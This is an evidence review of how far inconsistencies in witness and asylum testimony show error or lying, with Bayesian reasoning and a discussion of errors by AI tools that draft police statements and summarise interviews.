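It is less clear whether reminiscent details are less accurate than forgotten ones. Gilbert and Fisher found a significant difference, but most of the other studies did not. The comparison is difficult partly because a witness always produces a reminiscent detail later than a forgotten one, when her memory has had more time to fade. Stanley and Benjamin therefore gave one group its second test after the same delay as another group's first. They could then compare new items from the first group with items that the second group produced after that delay. Forgotten and reminiscent items were about equally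 accurate, although this comparison could have missed a small difference.

This is a problem for lawyers who rely on impeachment by omission. The cleaner may be wrong about the ladder, but mentioning it late is weak evidence that she is. There is little reason to distrust the ladder more than a detail that she gave the police and later forgot.

### What detectives, law students and jurors expect

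Krix and colleagues also asked 81 Dutch detectives to predict how the police students would do. The detectives averaged almost 20 years' experience, including about 13 years of interviewing witnesses. They watched the film, read a description of the interviews, and estimated how accurate each kind of detail would be.

| | Actual accuracy | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 87% | 46% |
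| Second statement | 86% | 27% |
| Consistent details | 92% | 55% |
| Forgotten details | 86% | 38% |
| Reminiscent details | 86% | 29% |
| Contradictory details | 40% | 25% |

The detectives thought reminiscent details were about as unreliable as contradictory ones. Almost half of them said they distrusted reminiscent details because of outside influence, such as media reports or conversations with other witnesses. Only one noted that a witness may be unable to recall every detail in a first interview.

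The detectives also greatly overestimated how often witnesses contradict themselves. Those who took part before a lesson on witness interviews guessed that 19% of the second statement would be contradictory, while those who took part after it guessed 30%. The lesson covered the reliability of witness accounts but not repeated interviews, and it seems to have made the detectives more suspicious without making them better judges.

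Some of the estimates are so low that the detectives may have misunderstood the task, since experienced investigators are unlikely to expect more than half of a fresh statement to be false. Some may have estimated how much of the film a witness would remember rather than how much of the statement would be true. Krix and colleagues explained the term "accuracy", but they had to drop 13 detectives from part of the analysis because the detectives' percentages did not add up to 100. But such a misunderstanding would not easily explain why the detectives rated reminiscent details so close to contradictions.

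Law students also distrust reminiscent details. Oeberst asked 28 students who had seen the projector incident, and 48 who had only read a summary, how many of these details were correct. Their average guesses were 22% and 26%, but the true figure was 71%. In an earlier experiment, in which she used a film, students guessed 19% when the true figure was 84%.

Stanley and Benjamin cite an experiment in which mock jurors who heard inconsistent testimony thought less of the witness and were less likely to convict. A tool that labels a reminiscent detail (one the witness left out of an earlier account) as a contradiction would therefore encourage a mistake people already tend to make.

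However, people can also be too ready to believe witnesses. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) showed members of the American public videos of witnesses who had tried to pick a laptop thief out of a line-up. The viewers believed 37% of the false identifications. Those whose judgements were no better than chance tended to cite the witness's consistency or amount of detail. The better judges paid more attention to what witnesses said about their view of the thief, their confidence and their memory for faces. Brief written instructions, including one with accuracy figures for different levels of confidence, did not make the viewers' judgements more accurate. Helm and Chen call the study exploratory, and it concerned line-ups rather than changes between two statements.

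### Whether the rest of the account is less reliable

A contradictory detail is likely to be wrong, but that doesn't show how far to trust the rest of the testimony. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell argue that people remember the components of an event largely independently, so a witness could be wrong about the thief's hair but right about the wallet. In 1999 Brewer and colleagues tested this with a bank robbery, sorting what witnesses recalled into five categories: the robbers' appearance, the robbers' actions, the bystanders' appearance, the bystanders' actions, and objects. Accuracy in one category had no meaningful relationship with accuracy in another. According to Helm and Chen, the current view is that we can infer "little or nothing" about the rest of the testimony from an inconsistency.

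Krix and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because students who made more contradictions tended to give less accurate second statements, with a correlation of −0.50. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Part of this correlation is automatic, because contradictory details are often wrong and count towards the statement's overall accuracy. When those details were left out, the correlation between the number of contradictions and the accuracy of the remaining details was −0.32, which is weaker but statistically significant. The number of reminiscent details had almost no relationship with accuracy.

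Stanley and Benjamin also found that students who produced more inconsistent items were less accurate even on the items they recalled both times. The correlation across both experiments was −0.55, though it fell to −0.25 without a few extreme cases.

These two results support each other less than they seem to. Stanley and Benjamin counted forgotten and reminiscent items rather than contradictions, because a student who types "hammer" in one test and leaves it out of the next has not contradicted herself. They therefore found a link with accuracy for kinds of difference that include reminiscence, and Krix and colleagues found no such link.

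The way people decide what to report may explain this. Stanley and Benjamin suggest that some people mention things they are barely sure of. Such guesses are often wrong, and people tend to report them on one test but not another, so those who guess more are both less accurate and less consistent. Krix and colleagues told their students not to guess, whereas Stanley and Benjamin's had to spend the full five minutes on each test and were encouraged to keep trying. The longer people try to come up with another answer, the more they may guess. If this is right, inconsistency should be a better sign of inaccuracy in a witness whom the police pressed for answers than in one who felt free to say "I don't know", but none of these experiments compared the two.

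| Study | What the researchers counted | What they compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krix and colleagues | Contradictions | Accuracy of the rest of the second statement | −0.32 |
| Krix and colleagues | Reminiscent details | Accuracy of the second statement | −0.03 |
| Gilbert and Fisher | Reminiscent details | Overall accuracy | −0.15 |
| Odinot and colleagues | Share of details repeated | Accuracy across both interviews | 0.16 |
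| Stanley and Benjamin | Forgotten and reminiscent items | Accuracy of repeated items | −0.55, or −0.25 without extreme cases |

Odinot and colleagues counted consistency rather than inconsistency, so their positive figure agrees in direction with most of the other results.

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe similar numbers. Gilbert and Fisher reported no significant link, but their correlation of −0.15 only just misses the usual threshold for significance if the calculation included all 168 students. Odinot and colleagues also found no significant link, but a sample of 80 is usually too small to detect a correlation of 0.16. Fisher and his collaborators describe correlations of between 0 and 0.35 across their experiments as relatively low. Krix and colleagues call their correlation of 0.32 moderate, though it falls within the same range.

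One way to see what such a correlation means is to pick two witnesses at random and bet that the one with more contradictions is less accurate about everything else. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning is

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(|*r*|)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. With no correlation, the chance is 50%. With Krix and colleagues' 0.32 it is about 60%, and with Gilbert and Fisher's 0.15 about 55%. Stanley and Benjamin's 0.55 gives 69%, but without the extreme cases this drops to 58%.

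The difference in accuracy is also small. In Krix and colleagues' experiment, the students' second statements were similarly accurate, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. If accuracy in the rest of the statement varied as much as in the whole, we would expect a student who made more contradictions than about five in six of the others to be about 1.5 points less accurate than average, or roughly 84% instead of 86%. Real witnesses may differ from each other more than police students do, which would make the gap larger.

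Some people seem to be better witnesses than others. Tsao and Tseng (2025), in *Can within-individual consistency in episodic recall be used to retrospectively estimate eyewitness memory?*, showed people two filmed burglaries a week apart. Those who were more accurate about one tended to be more accurate about the other, mostly on details central to the crime. Errors in one part of an account could therefore plausibly be a sign of errors elsewhere. But Tsao and Tseng propose testing a witness's memory with a second, staged event. Because investigators know what happened in that event, this tests her accuracy more directly than counting her contradictions does.

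The evidence suggests that contradictions are weakly linked to a witness's accuracy, and that the link for forgotten and reminiscent details is weaker and less certain. Stanley and Benjamin would be suspicious only of witnesses with an excessive number of inconsistencies, but they do not say how many is excessive. This is a problem for any tool that adds up all the differences between two accounts into one score. In Krix and colleagues' experiment, there were eight reminiscent details for every contradictory one, so reminiscent details would make up most of the score despite being almost useless for judging the witness's accuracy.

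### From films and lists to real cases

The people in these experiments had an easier task than most real witnesses. They were safe, they had no reason to lie, and nobody asked them leading questions. Most also knew they were watching something for a study. Oeberst's students did not, and their reminiscent details were less accurate than those in her earlier film experiment (71% compared with 84%). This could mean that real events are harder, but only 22 students added anything, and at least half of them got every new detail right.

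Real investigations also last longer. In Odinot and colleagues' experiment, people first interviewed a week after the film were about 76% accurate, compared with 83% or 84% for those interviewed straight away. *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?* (2026) covers a longer period, and found that witnesses correctly reported about two thirds of a seizure's features immediately afterwards, 59% after two weeks and 53% after seven. The seizure figures are shares of all the features, so they can't be compared directly with Krix and colleagues' 86%, which is the share of reported details that were correct. A witness who says less when she is unsure can score low on the first measure and high on the second.

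Outside the laboratory, contradictions still seem to be much less common than other differences. In *Fade In, Fade Out*, a study of people's memories of their own lives, participants described the same events in two sessions. Only 43% of the details in the second session matched the first. Most of the rest were new, and few were contradictions. Nobody could check whether the memories were accurate, which is the usual problem with real events.

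Records sometimes allow a partial check of a witness's accuracy. *What does current science tell us about the accuracy, reliability, and completeness of intoxicated witnesses?* examines the testimony of a man who had been drinking on the night he witnessed the murder of a prime minister. In his first interview he said a coat came below the knee, and three days later he said "to the knee". He also thought his group had left a restaurant around 11 p.m., and camera records placed them at a cash machine 15 minutes later. Although his description of the coat changed, he was roughly right about the time. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people remember different parts of an event separately.

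*Collaborative interviewing of eyewitnesses* (van Rosmalen and Vredeveldt, 2024) is a field study of real witnesses whom investigators interviewed together. When witnesses repeated or built on each other's remarks, new and highly relevant details could emerge. The study had a small sample and no control group. Interviewing people together also makes it harder to tell what each of them remembered independently.

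Differences between witnesses need the same caution as changes in one person's account. Criminal Legal News' *UK study consistency among pairs child witnesses shows surprising results* describes research in which pairs of children reported on the same event. Only one child in the pair mentioned between 32% and 55% of the details, yet all of these were accurate. If one witness mentions a van and another doesn't, the omission is poor evidence that there was no van.

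A change deserves much more suspicion when a witness who first failed to pick the suspect, or did so only hesitantly, later identifies them at trial. The psychologist John Wixted analysed more than 900 cases in which courts had convicted people after a mistaken identification and later cleared them. His team found records of the first identification in 208 of them, as BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* reports. In 190 of those, the witness at first said that the suspect was not in the line-up, picked someone else, or chose the suspect only hesitantly, but was identifying the defendant by the time of the trial.

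Wixted's figures show how much a court can lose by ignoring a witness's first answer, but not how often a witness who becomes more certain is mistaken, because he studied only wrongful convictions. A witness who "wasn't sure" before trial and is certain on the stand may not have contradicted herself, but her growing certainty could come from seeing the suspect again or hearing that she had picked the right man. Wixted argues that courts should rely mainly on the first identification test, before anything has had much chance to contaminate the witness's memory. A system that compares her statements should therefore keep the words "wasn't sure" and the date she said them.

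## Whether inconsistency shows that a witness is lying

A witness who gets something wrong may be mistaken or may be lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, so an honest error is not a lie, however wrong it is. People who treat a contradiction as a sign of lying usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do.
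2. This witness's account contains a contradiction.
3. So she is probably lying.

A witness who seems to have contradicted herself has often only left out or added a detail. Even if she did contradict herself, and liars do so more often than honest witnesses, it doesn't follow that she is lying. People with measles have a fever more often than people without it, yet most people with a fever don't have measles. We also need to know how much more often liars contradict themselves, and how likely the witness was to be lying before anyone compared her statements.

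### How far a contradiction moves the odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two quantities. If *C* is the contradiction, then

*P*(lying | *C*) / *P*(honest | *C*) = [*P*(*C* | lying) / *P*(*C* | honest)] × [*P*(lying) / *P*(honest)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often liars and honest people produce such a contradiction. The second is the odds that the witness is lying, before the contradiction is considered. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged.

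Suppose one witness in five lies, so the odds of lying are 1 to 4. If 60% of liars and 50% of honest witnesses change some detail between interviews, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a change raises the chance that the witness is lying from 20% to only 23%. If only 5% of honest witnesses changed a detail, the ratio would be 12 and the chance 75%. The results differ only because honest witnesses change their accounts less often in the second case.

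The best estimates of how much liars and truth-tellers differ in consistency come from *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It covers four kinds of consistency that Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag had reviewed earlier in *The inconsistent suspect*. For each kind, it gives an effect size, *g*, which measures the difference in standard deviations.

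The last two columns below convert *g* into the terms of the formula for a witness who is more inconsistent than nine in ten honest people. The conversion treats inconsistency as following a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. The figures are rough because contradictions are too rare to fit such a curve well.

| What disagrees | *g* | Likelihood ratio | Chance of lying, starting from 20% |
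|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements by one person | 0.05 | 1.1 | 21% |
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Accounts from members of a group | 0.39 | 1.9 | 32% |
| A statement and other evidence | 1.38 | 5.4 | 57% |

The first row compares what a witness said before with what she says now, which is the comparison lawyers make most often. Liars were as consistent as truth-tellers, and the data were almost ten times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference as under the hypothesis of a difference. The group result was inconclusive.

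The first premise in the second row has some support. Liars were slightly less consistent within a single statement, mainly because of contradictions. But contradictions were rare, and *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* describes the effect as small and fragile.

### Why liars can be as consistent as honest people

A liar who expects a second interview has good reason to rehearse her story and repeat it. An honest witness is more likely to search her memory again, and she may remember something new. In an experiment by Hudson and colleagues, which Dianiska and Meissner describe, truth-tellers added more details in a second interview than liars did. If real witnesses behave like this, the likelihood ratio for an added detail is below 1, and the cleaner's late mention of a ladder is slight evidence that she is honest.

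Dianiska and Meissner's scavenger-hunt experiment compared true and false accounts from the same people. Students visited two areas of a university campus, then described one visit truthfully and made up a visit to a third area. They had five or six minutes to prepare the lie, and the most believable student would win $25. A week later, 70 of them told both stories again.

The students repeated an average of 19.6 details from their true stories and 16.9 from their false ones. Much of this modest difference may be due to length, because the true stories contained about 11% more detail overall. True and false stories did not differ significantly in how many details the students dropped or added. Dianiska and Meissner also coded contradictions but reported no separate comparison for them, so their experiment doesn't directly test the first premise. They also recruited fewer students than planned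 because of the pandemic.

Interviewers can make it harder for liars to repeat their answers. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, the researchers asked focused questions, some of them about minor details, and told people to answer without delay. They also left a longer gap before the second interview and did not warn anyone about it. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers. Questions about minor details did not expose liars better than questions about central ones, though the researchers had expected them to.

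Unexpected questions can also expose people who have agreed on a story. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed as much as truthful pairs on questions they had anticipated, but less on unexpected ones, such as where things were in a room. Agreement on the unexpected questions identified truthful and lying pairs correctly 60% to 80% of the time.

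Software that reads a case file cannot choose what the witness was asked. If the police asked the obvious questions in both interviews, a prepared liar's two statements may match almost perfectly. The absence of contradictions in such statements is therefore little reason to believe the witness.

### Asylum decisions

Officials who decide asylum claims often have little evidence apart from the applicant's own account. *Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015) describes a 2005 study of Swedish Migration Board staff by the psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues. The most common rule of thumb the study found was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions. *Practitioners' beliefs about deception* (Stromwall, Granhag and Hartwig) reviews surveys in which police officers and other professionals also said that lies are less consistent than true accounts.

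Canadian decisions rejecting refugee claims show how much can depend on this belief. In *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections*, Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie (2025) analysed 89 decisions from 2019 in which the adjudicator found that the claimant had lied. Inconsistency was among the reasons in 78 of them. Refugee lawyers working on the study judged that in 32 of those 78, inconsistency alone would arguably have been enough to support the finding. Evans Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that an adjudicator may write down the reason that is easiest to defend rather than the one that persuaded her.

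Adjudicators also infer lies from omissions. *Sin of omission* examined 259 Canadian decisions that concluded the claimant was lying. In 128 of them, the adjudicator relied on something missing from the written narrative. That inference assumes that claimants knew what the narrative was supposed to contain.

Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (*Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, 2002) interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice, between three and 32 weeks apart, to find out how often honest refugees change their accounts. The British government had already let them stay under a group programme, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. Each described one traumatic and one ordinary event, answered the same 15 questions about each, and rated every detail as central or peripheral to the experience.

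All 39 participants changed something between interviews. On average there were 32 discrepancies for every 100 details in the first interview, though this count included new information as well as conflicting answers. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group and later said that the police had beaten the group badly. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that his mood may have differed between the interviews. Other participants had lived through several similar events and may have described a different one the second time.

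These results limit what a single discrepancy can prove. If every honest person produces at least one, the likelihood ratio for finding one cannot exceed 1, even if every liar produces one too. If only 92% of honest people did, which is about the lowest share that a sample of 39 comfortably allows, the ratio still could not exceed 1.09. A large number of discrepancies could still be informative, but the number varied widely among these refugees, from almost none to 65 per 100 details.

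Discrepancies were more common in peripheral details than in central ones. They also increased with the time between interviews, but only among people with many symptoms of post-traumatic stress, for whom the correlation was 0.70. Applicants with more symptoms may therefore look less honest when the authorities wait longer between interviews. The finding about delay needs to be replicated, because Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted it. The Bosnians also waited 159 days on average, compared with 29 for the Kosovans, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from other differences between the two groups.

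Later work on asylum seekers in the United States also links psychological illness to memory problems. Saadi, Hampton and colleagues (2021) read 193 affidavits by clinicians for *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, and 21% of the affidavits recorded memory loss. The odds of memory loss were about three times as high for applicants with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. One elderly woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo compressed several years of events into a few months. An official comparing her dates would find many conflicts, all of which could be explained without assuming that she lied.

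Some changes in a witness's account are not conflicts. Herlihy and Turner describe a woman who told researchers, following the police record, that a sexual assault had happened in the early hours of Tuesday morning. Later she thought of it as happening when she left her house on Monday night. Many people would use either description for one o'clock in the morning.

None of these studies compared honest applicants with dishonest ones, so they supply only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Herlihy and Turner accept that some applicants lie and that invented accounts may be inconsistent. They say the next challenge is to find out whether the two groups show different patterns of inconsistency, for example whether an outright contradiction is stronger evidence of lying than an added detail.

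### Evidence the suspect does not know about

A statement most strongly suggests a lie when it conflicts with reliable evidence that the speaker doesn't know the police have. Psychologists have developed an interviewing method based on this principle, called the strategic use of evidence (SUE).

Suppose CCTV shows a man in a shopping mall where a shop was robbed. The interviewer asks him what he did that day and where he was, without mentioning the footage. An innocent shopper has no reason to hide his visit, whereas the robber will be tempted to leave it out or deny it. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* explains that if the robber begins to suspect that the police have footage, he may admit to being in the mall but not in the shop, and so contradict his earlier answer as well.

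The interviewer can also reveal the evidence in stages. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, she first says that the police have information about a recent visit to the central station. At the end she says that CCTV shows the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box there at 7.30 p.m. on 24 August. At each stage a liar has to guess how much she knows.

This approach improves both halves of the likelihood ratio, because guilty suspects have a reason to contradict the evidence and innocent ones usually don't. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* found the largest differences when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022), Brennen and Magnussen consider SUE by far the most promising method for human interviewers, and cite effect sizes of 1.06 and 1.72 from two earlier meta-analyses. The larger figure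 comes from *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), which recommends considerable caution about the size of some effects because it found signs that small studies had distorted them.

Most of these experiments use a staged crime. Some participants commit it while others do something similar but lawful, so the researchers know what each person did. Even innocent participants sometimes contradict the evidence, so Brennen and Magnussen say that such a conflict calls for further investigation rather than an immediate conclusion of guilt.

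Brennen and Magnussen are much less cautious in their final advice, where they write that "a person is lying if what they say is inconsistent" with their other statements or with other evidence. Earlier in the same article, they say only that contradictory accounts suggest at least one is incorrect. The final advice is too strong as a general rule, because an honest person can misremember, and the later meta-analyses found no difference between liars and truth-tellers across repeated statements. It may be a reasonable working rule for a detective whose suspect denies being somewhere that clear footage places him.

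The cleaner said she did not go back in, but the door log shows her badge entering at 21:40, a conflict like those in SUE experiments. How much this counts against her depends partly on whether she knew about the log. If the officer had already shown it to her, a liar would probably have adjusted her story to fit, so a flat denial would be weaker evidence of lying. It also matters whether she had any reason to hide a return and whether she would remember one. The evidence must also be correct, as van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021) stress in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, and the log records only the badge.

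### Judging a statement by its content

Other methods look for signs of truth in the statement itself. The most widely used, according to Brennen and Magnussen, is Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), which courts in many countries admit as evidence. An assessor checks for features that people are thought to include more often when they describe something they really experienced, such as unexpected complications or an admission that they can't remember something.

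True and false statements differ on these criteria, with an effect size of about 1.0 in one meta-analysis and 0.74 in a later one that accounted for research bias. But the two groups overlap too much to show whether one person is lying. Even using the higher figure, an assessor who wanted to catch 95% of lies would also class 75% of true statements as lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. An assessor who limited false alarms to 1% would catch fewer than 9% of lies, so a "lie" verdict would be substantial evidence but very rare.

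The verifiability approach counts details that someone could check, such as a ride on the number 25 bus as opposed to time spent alone in a kitchen. Truth-tellers give more of these details than liars do, with a moderate effect size of 0.49. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021) found a larger effect for alibis but a smaller one when people had an incentive to appear credible, as most real suspects do. It also calls for bigger samples and independent replications.

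### AI lie detectors

Some tools for lawyers, such as U.S. Legal Support's, also flag micro-expressions, very brief facial movements. Brennen and Magnussen report that more than 50 years of research and several hundred studies have produced no reliable non-verbal cue to lying, and that researchers no longer expect micro-expressions to provide one.

Systems that analyse words have done better. Brennen and Magnussen describe one algorithm that correctly classified about 70% of a set of videos from real trials, substantially more than people who watched the same clips. Another classified descriptions of plans for the coming week, some true and some invented, and was right 69% of the time. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites a meta-analysis which found that people average about 54% when they judge lies from behaviour, compared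 with 50% for guessing.

Both algorithms were research systems rather than products for lawyers, and newer models may be more accurate. But even with better software, nobody can be certain who lied in many real trials, so a system trained on trial videos and their verdicts could learn to repeat the jury's mistakes.

Accuracy of 70% would still be far too low for judging witnesses. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 witnesses are lying, and that a detector correctly classifies 70% of the liars and 70% of the honest witnesses. It would flag 35 liars and 285 honest witnesses. A detector with 90% accuracy for each group would flag 45 liars and 95 honest witnesses, so about two thirds of the witnesses it flagged would be honest.

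Having a person check the verdict may not help. In the study of weekly plans, accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule the algorithm's decisions. A reviewer can try to reconcile two conflicting passages, but a deception score gives her nothing comparable to check, so she may fall back on her own impression of the witness.

### What a checking system can infer

A system usually cannot tell from a contradiction between two statements that a witness is lying, because lying depends on what she believed and intended, and the text seldom provides evidence of that.

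Software could still help an investigator judge how much a conflict matters. If the interview transcript is in the file, the software can find where the officer first mentioned the door log and report whether the cleaner's denial that she went back in came before or after that. It can also show how much time passed between her interviews and whether the detail was central to what she described. These facts affect the likelihood ratio, and a reader can check each one.

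The system should not convert conflicts in the night cleaner's testimony into a probability that she is lying. That requires knowing how often honest night cleaners produce the same conflict under similar questioning, which none of these experiments measured. The system also should not rate a witness as more credible for having no contradictions, since a careful liar can avoid them by repeating herself.

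## When the record itself is wrong

A conflict between testimony and a record doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether someone has misread one of them. The person or machine that produced the record can make mistakes, even though the record may seem safer to trust than a witness who could forget or lie.

How much a conflict counts against a witness therefore depends on how often records of that kind are wrong. Suppose that she is wrong about a detail with probability *a*, that the record is wrong about it with probability *b*, and that any mistake on either side produces a conflict. If the mistakes are independent,

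*P*(record wrong | conflict) = *b* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*)

If the testimony and the record are each wrong 10% of the time, the record is wrong in 53% of conflicts. If the record is wrong only 1% of the time, the figure falls to 9%.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks of using LLMs in policing, cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an earlier example of the problem. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, many of whom had insisted they took nothing.

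### Badges, clocks and call notes

The cleaner denies going back inside, which conflicts with the badge entry at 21:40, but someone else may have been using her badge. A door log can also be incomplete, because someone who follows a colleague through an open door leaves no entry.

The door clock may be wrong too. It timed both of the cleaner's entries, so a wrong setting would probably shift them together, and her badge would still have come back 26 minutes after it left. But the setting matters for the call note, which says that she left at eight. If nobody put the clock back in autumn, it would run an hour fast, and the exit logged at 21:14 would have happened at 20:14. The note would then be roughly right and her "about nine" would be wrong. An investigator can test this by using a badge at the door and comparing the logged time with the time on a phone, provided that nobody has reset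 the clock since.

The call note may also be wrong. The call handler may have misheard her, or written down when her shift was supposed to end rather than when it did. If the police recorded the call, the recording would show what she said.

Interpreters and transcription software can also change a witness's words. Calder and colleagues warn, for example, that LLMs struggle to translate idioms and dialect. Software that guesses who is speaking could assign the officer's "so you went back in" to the cleaner, and her transcript would then contain an admission she never made. Some systems use an LLM to correct such mistakes, but Calder and colleagues cite research in which an LLM that wasn't trained for the task introduced more errors.

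### What officers write down

Police officers often write witnesses' statements for them, though the statements look like the witnesses' own words. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 handwritten statements from real British investigations, most of them into thefts, with recordings of the interviews. All 15 differed from what the witnesses had said, even though the witnesses had signed them as accurate.

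The table adds up the counts for the 15 cases, which cover 3,572 details.

| What happened to the detail | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer wrote it down correctly | 2,365 | 66% | |
| The officer already knew it | 216 | 6% | The witness's address |
| The officer left it out | 520 | 15% | "Car was definitely a Metro" |
| The officer added it | 252 | 7% | "There were no obstructions to my view" |
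| The officer distorted it | 209 | 6% | "Few of the lads" became "Gang of youths" |
| The officer contradicted it | 10 | 0.3% | "Couldn't hear what was being said" became "I recall the conversation during this" |

Not counting omissions, 15% of the details in the written statements were ones the witness had not given or had given differently. One long statement contains 105 of the 252 additions, but without it the figure is still 14%.

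Officers distorted or contradicted about 7% of the details they wrote down. In Krix and colleagues' experiment with police students, contradictory details made up 3.4% of the second statement. The two studies are too different for an exact comparison, and many of the distortions were slight. Still, a tool that compares testimony with a police statement could easily find more conflicts introduced by the officer than by the witness.

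Omissions can also cause trouble. One witness told the officer "I didn't actually see any damage", and the officer left it out of the record. If she had said the same thing at trial, a lawyer could have asked why she never told the police.

The sample is small, and one researcher did most of the coding, although a second checked four of the cases and agreed almost completely. Earlier studies that Milne and colleagues review found similar problems. In one, 13 American investigators interviewed a mock witness, and their reports left out 68% of what the witness had said. In another, interviewers' supposedly verbatim notes of 20 real interviews with children lacked a quarter of the relevant details.

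According to research that Milne and colleagues cite, witnesses often fail to notice errors in the statements they sign, so a signature is a weak safeguard. Witnesses may also reread their statements before trial, and a mistake can then alter what they remember. Their testimony would match the record, and comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

### Statements and reports drafted by AI

Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, has tested software called ADA that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribes the audio and produces a statement in two or three minutes, and the officer and the witness then check it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied ADA's first version in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*.

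The developers' error log included details that ADA had invented. ADA described a woman as having brown hair, although nobody had described her, and added that a threat occurred at about 18:00, although the victim had given no time. One draft also stated that the weather was clear and that "there were no obstructions to my view". An officer in Milne and colleagues' study had added almost the same sentence. Police statements often cover how well the witness could see, so both the officer and the software may have added what such statements usually contain.

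An invented time is especially dangerous. Suppose the record of a victim's statement includes a time, 18:00, that she never gave. If phone data later placed the suspect in another town at 18:00, a checking system would correctly report that the statement and the data conflict, and the victim would appear to have made a false accusation.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also print parts of two statements that came from the same interview, with the details disguised.

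| | Officer's statement | ADA's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the assault | She refused to give him more money | She had locked her phone |
| When it happened | A Sunday, with the full date | "On a Sunday morning" |
| Her emergency call | He knocked the phone out of her hand | He took the phone and ended the call |

A lawyer who had both versions could accuse the woman of changing her story about the phone, even though she had given only one interview. Someone would have to check the recording to find out which version was right.

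The examples show the kinds of mistakes that can happen, but not how often current software makes them. The developers corrected many early faults, and by March 2025 a redesigned version was ready for its first trials. Officers who used ADA were confident that the final statement would be accurate, because both the officer and the witness would read it.

Correcting an invented detail may not remove it from the record. Calder and colleagues explain that in England and Wales the faulty draft should still go on the schedule of unused material, which lists for the defence the material that the prosecution is not relying on. The defence could then use the draft to suggest that the witness had first said something else. AI drafting can also make two officers' statements nearly identical if both are put through the same LLM, and a lawyer could then suggest that the officers had colluded.

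Hundreds of police departments in the United States use Draft One, an Axon product that drafts reports from body-camera audio. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test on a past case, first reported by Australia's ABC News. According to the draft, someone had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage reported that she said there had been "no threats or anything like that". If the draft had become the official report, her truthful testimony in court would have contradicted it.

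Some errors are easier to spot than others. Tangermann, a journalist at Futurism, reports that the police in Heber City, Utah, had to explain why an AI-written report said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up dialogue from a film playing in the background. A wrong name or number plate is harder to spot because it looks much more plausible. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes emails from police in an Indiana town about Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in forms. Form One got names and plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera.

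Supervisors may not catch such errors. Adams et al. asked 92 experienced American police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones AI had helped to write. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the Draft One reports, but rated them lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They still approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time.

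The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not whether they matched the footage. Accuracy was one of several qualities the supervisors rated, so a single result with *p* = 0.038 could be chance. The equal approval rates are still a reason not to treat a supervisor's signature as proof that someone has checked an AI-drafted report.

### The Home Office's interview summaries

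Asylum officials in Britain now use AI to summarise interviews, where a small change of wording can matter a great deal. If a summary had reduced Serra's "about 11 or 12" countries to "12 countries", the difference from the ten on his written application would have looked larger and more definite.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot of the summary tool in two decision-making units. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the tool uses an LLM to condense them. The pilot had two eight-week phases in 2024:

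| | Officials with the tool | Officials without it |
|---|---|---|
| May to June | 60 | 15 |
| September to October | 45 | 15 |

The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, though the times were self-reported.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it, and removed from the pilot the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. Only 26 officials answered a survey after the first phase. About six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries, and just 42% felt that the summaries gave them the right amount of information.

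The summaries also had no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simpler, but some officials said the omission reduced the time they saved. It also makes conflicts harder to check, because an official who finds that a summary disagrees with an applicant's written statement has to search the transcript for the original answer.

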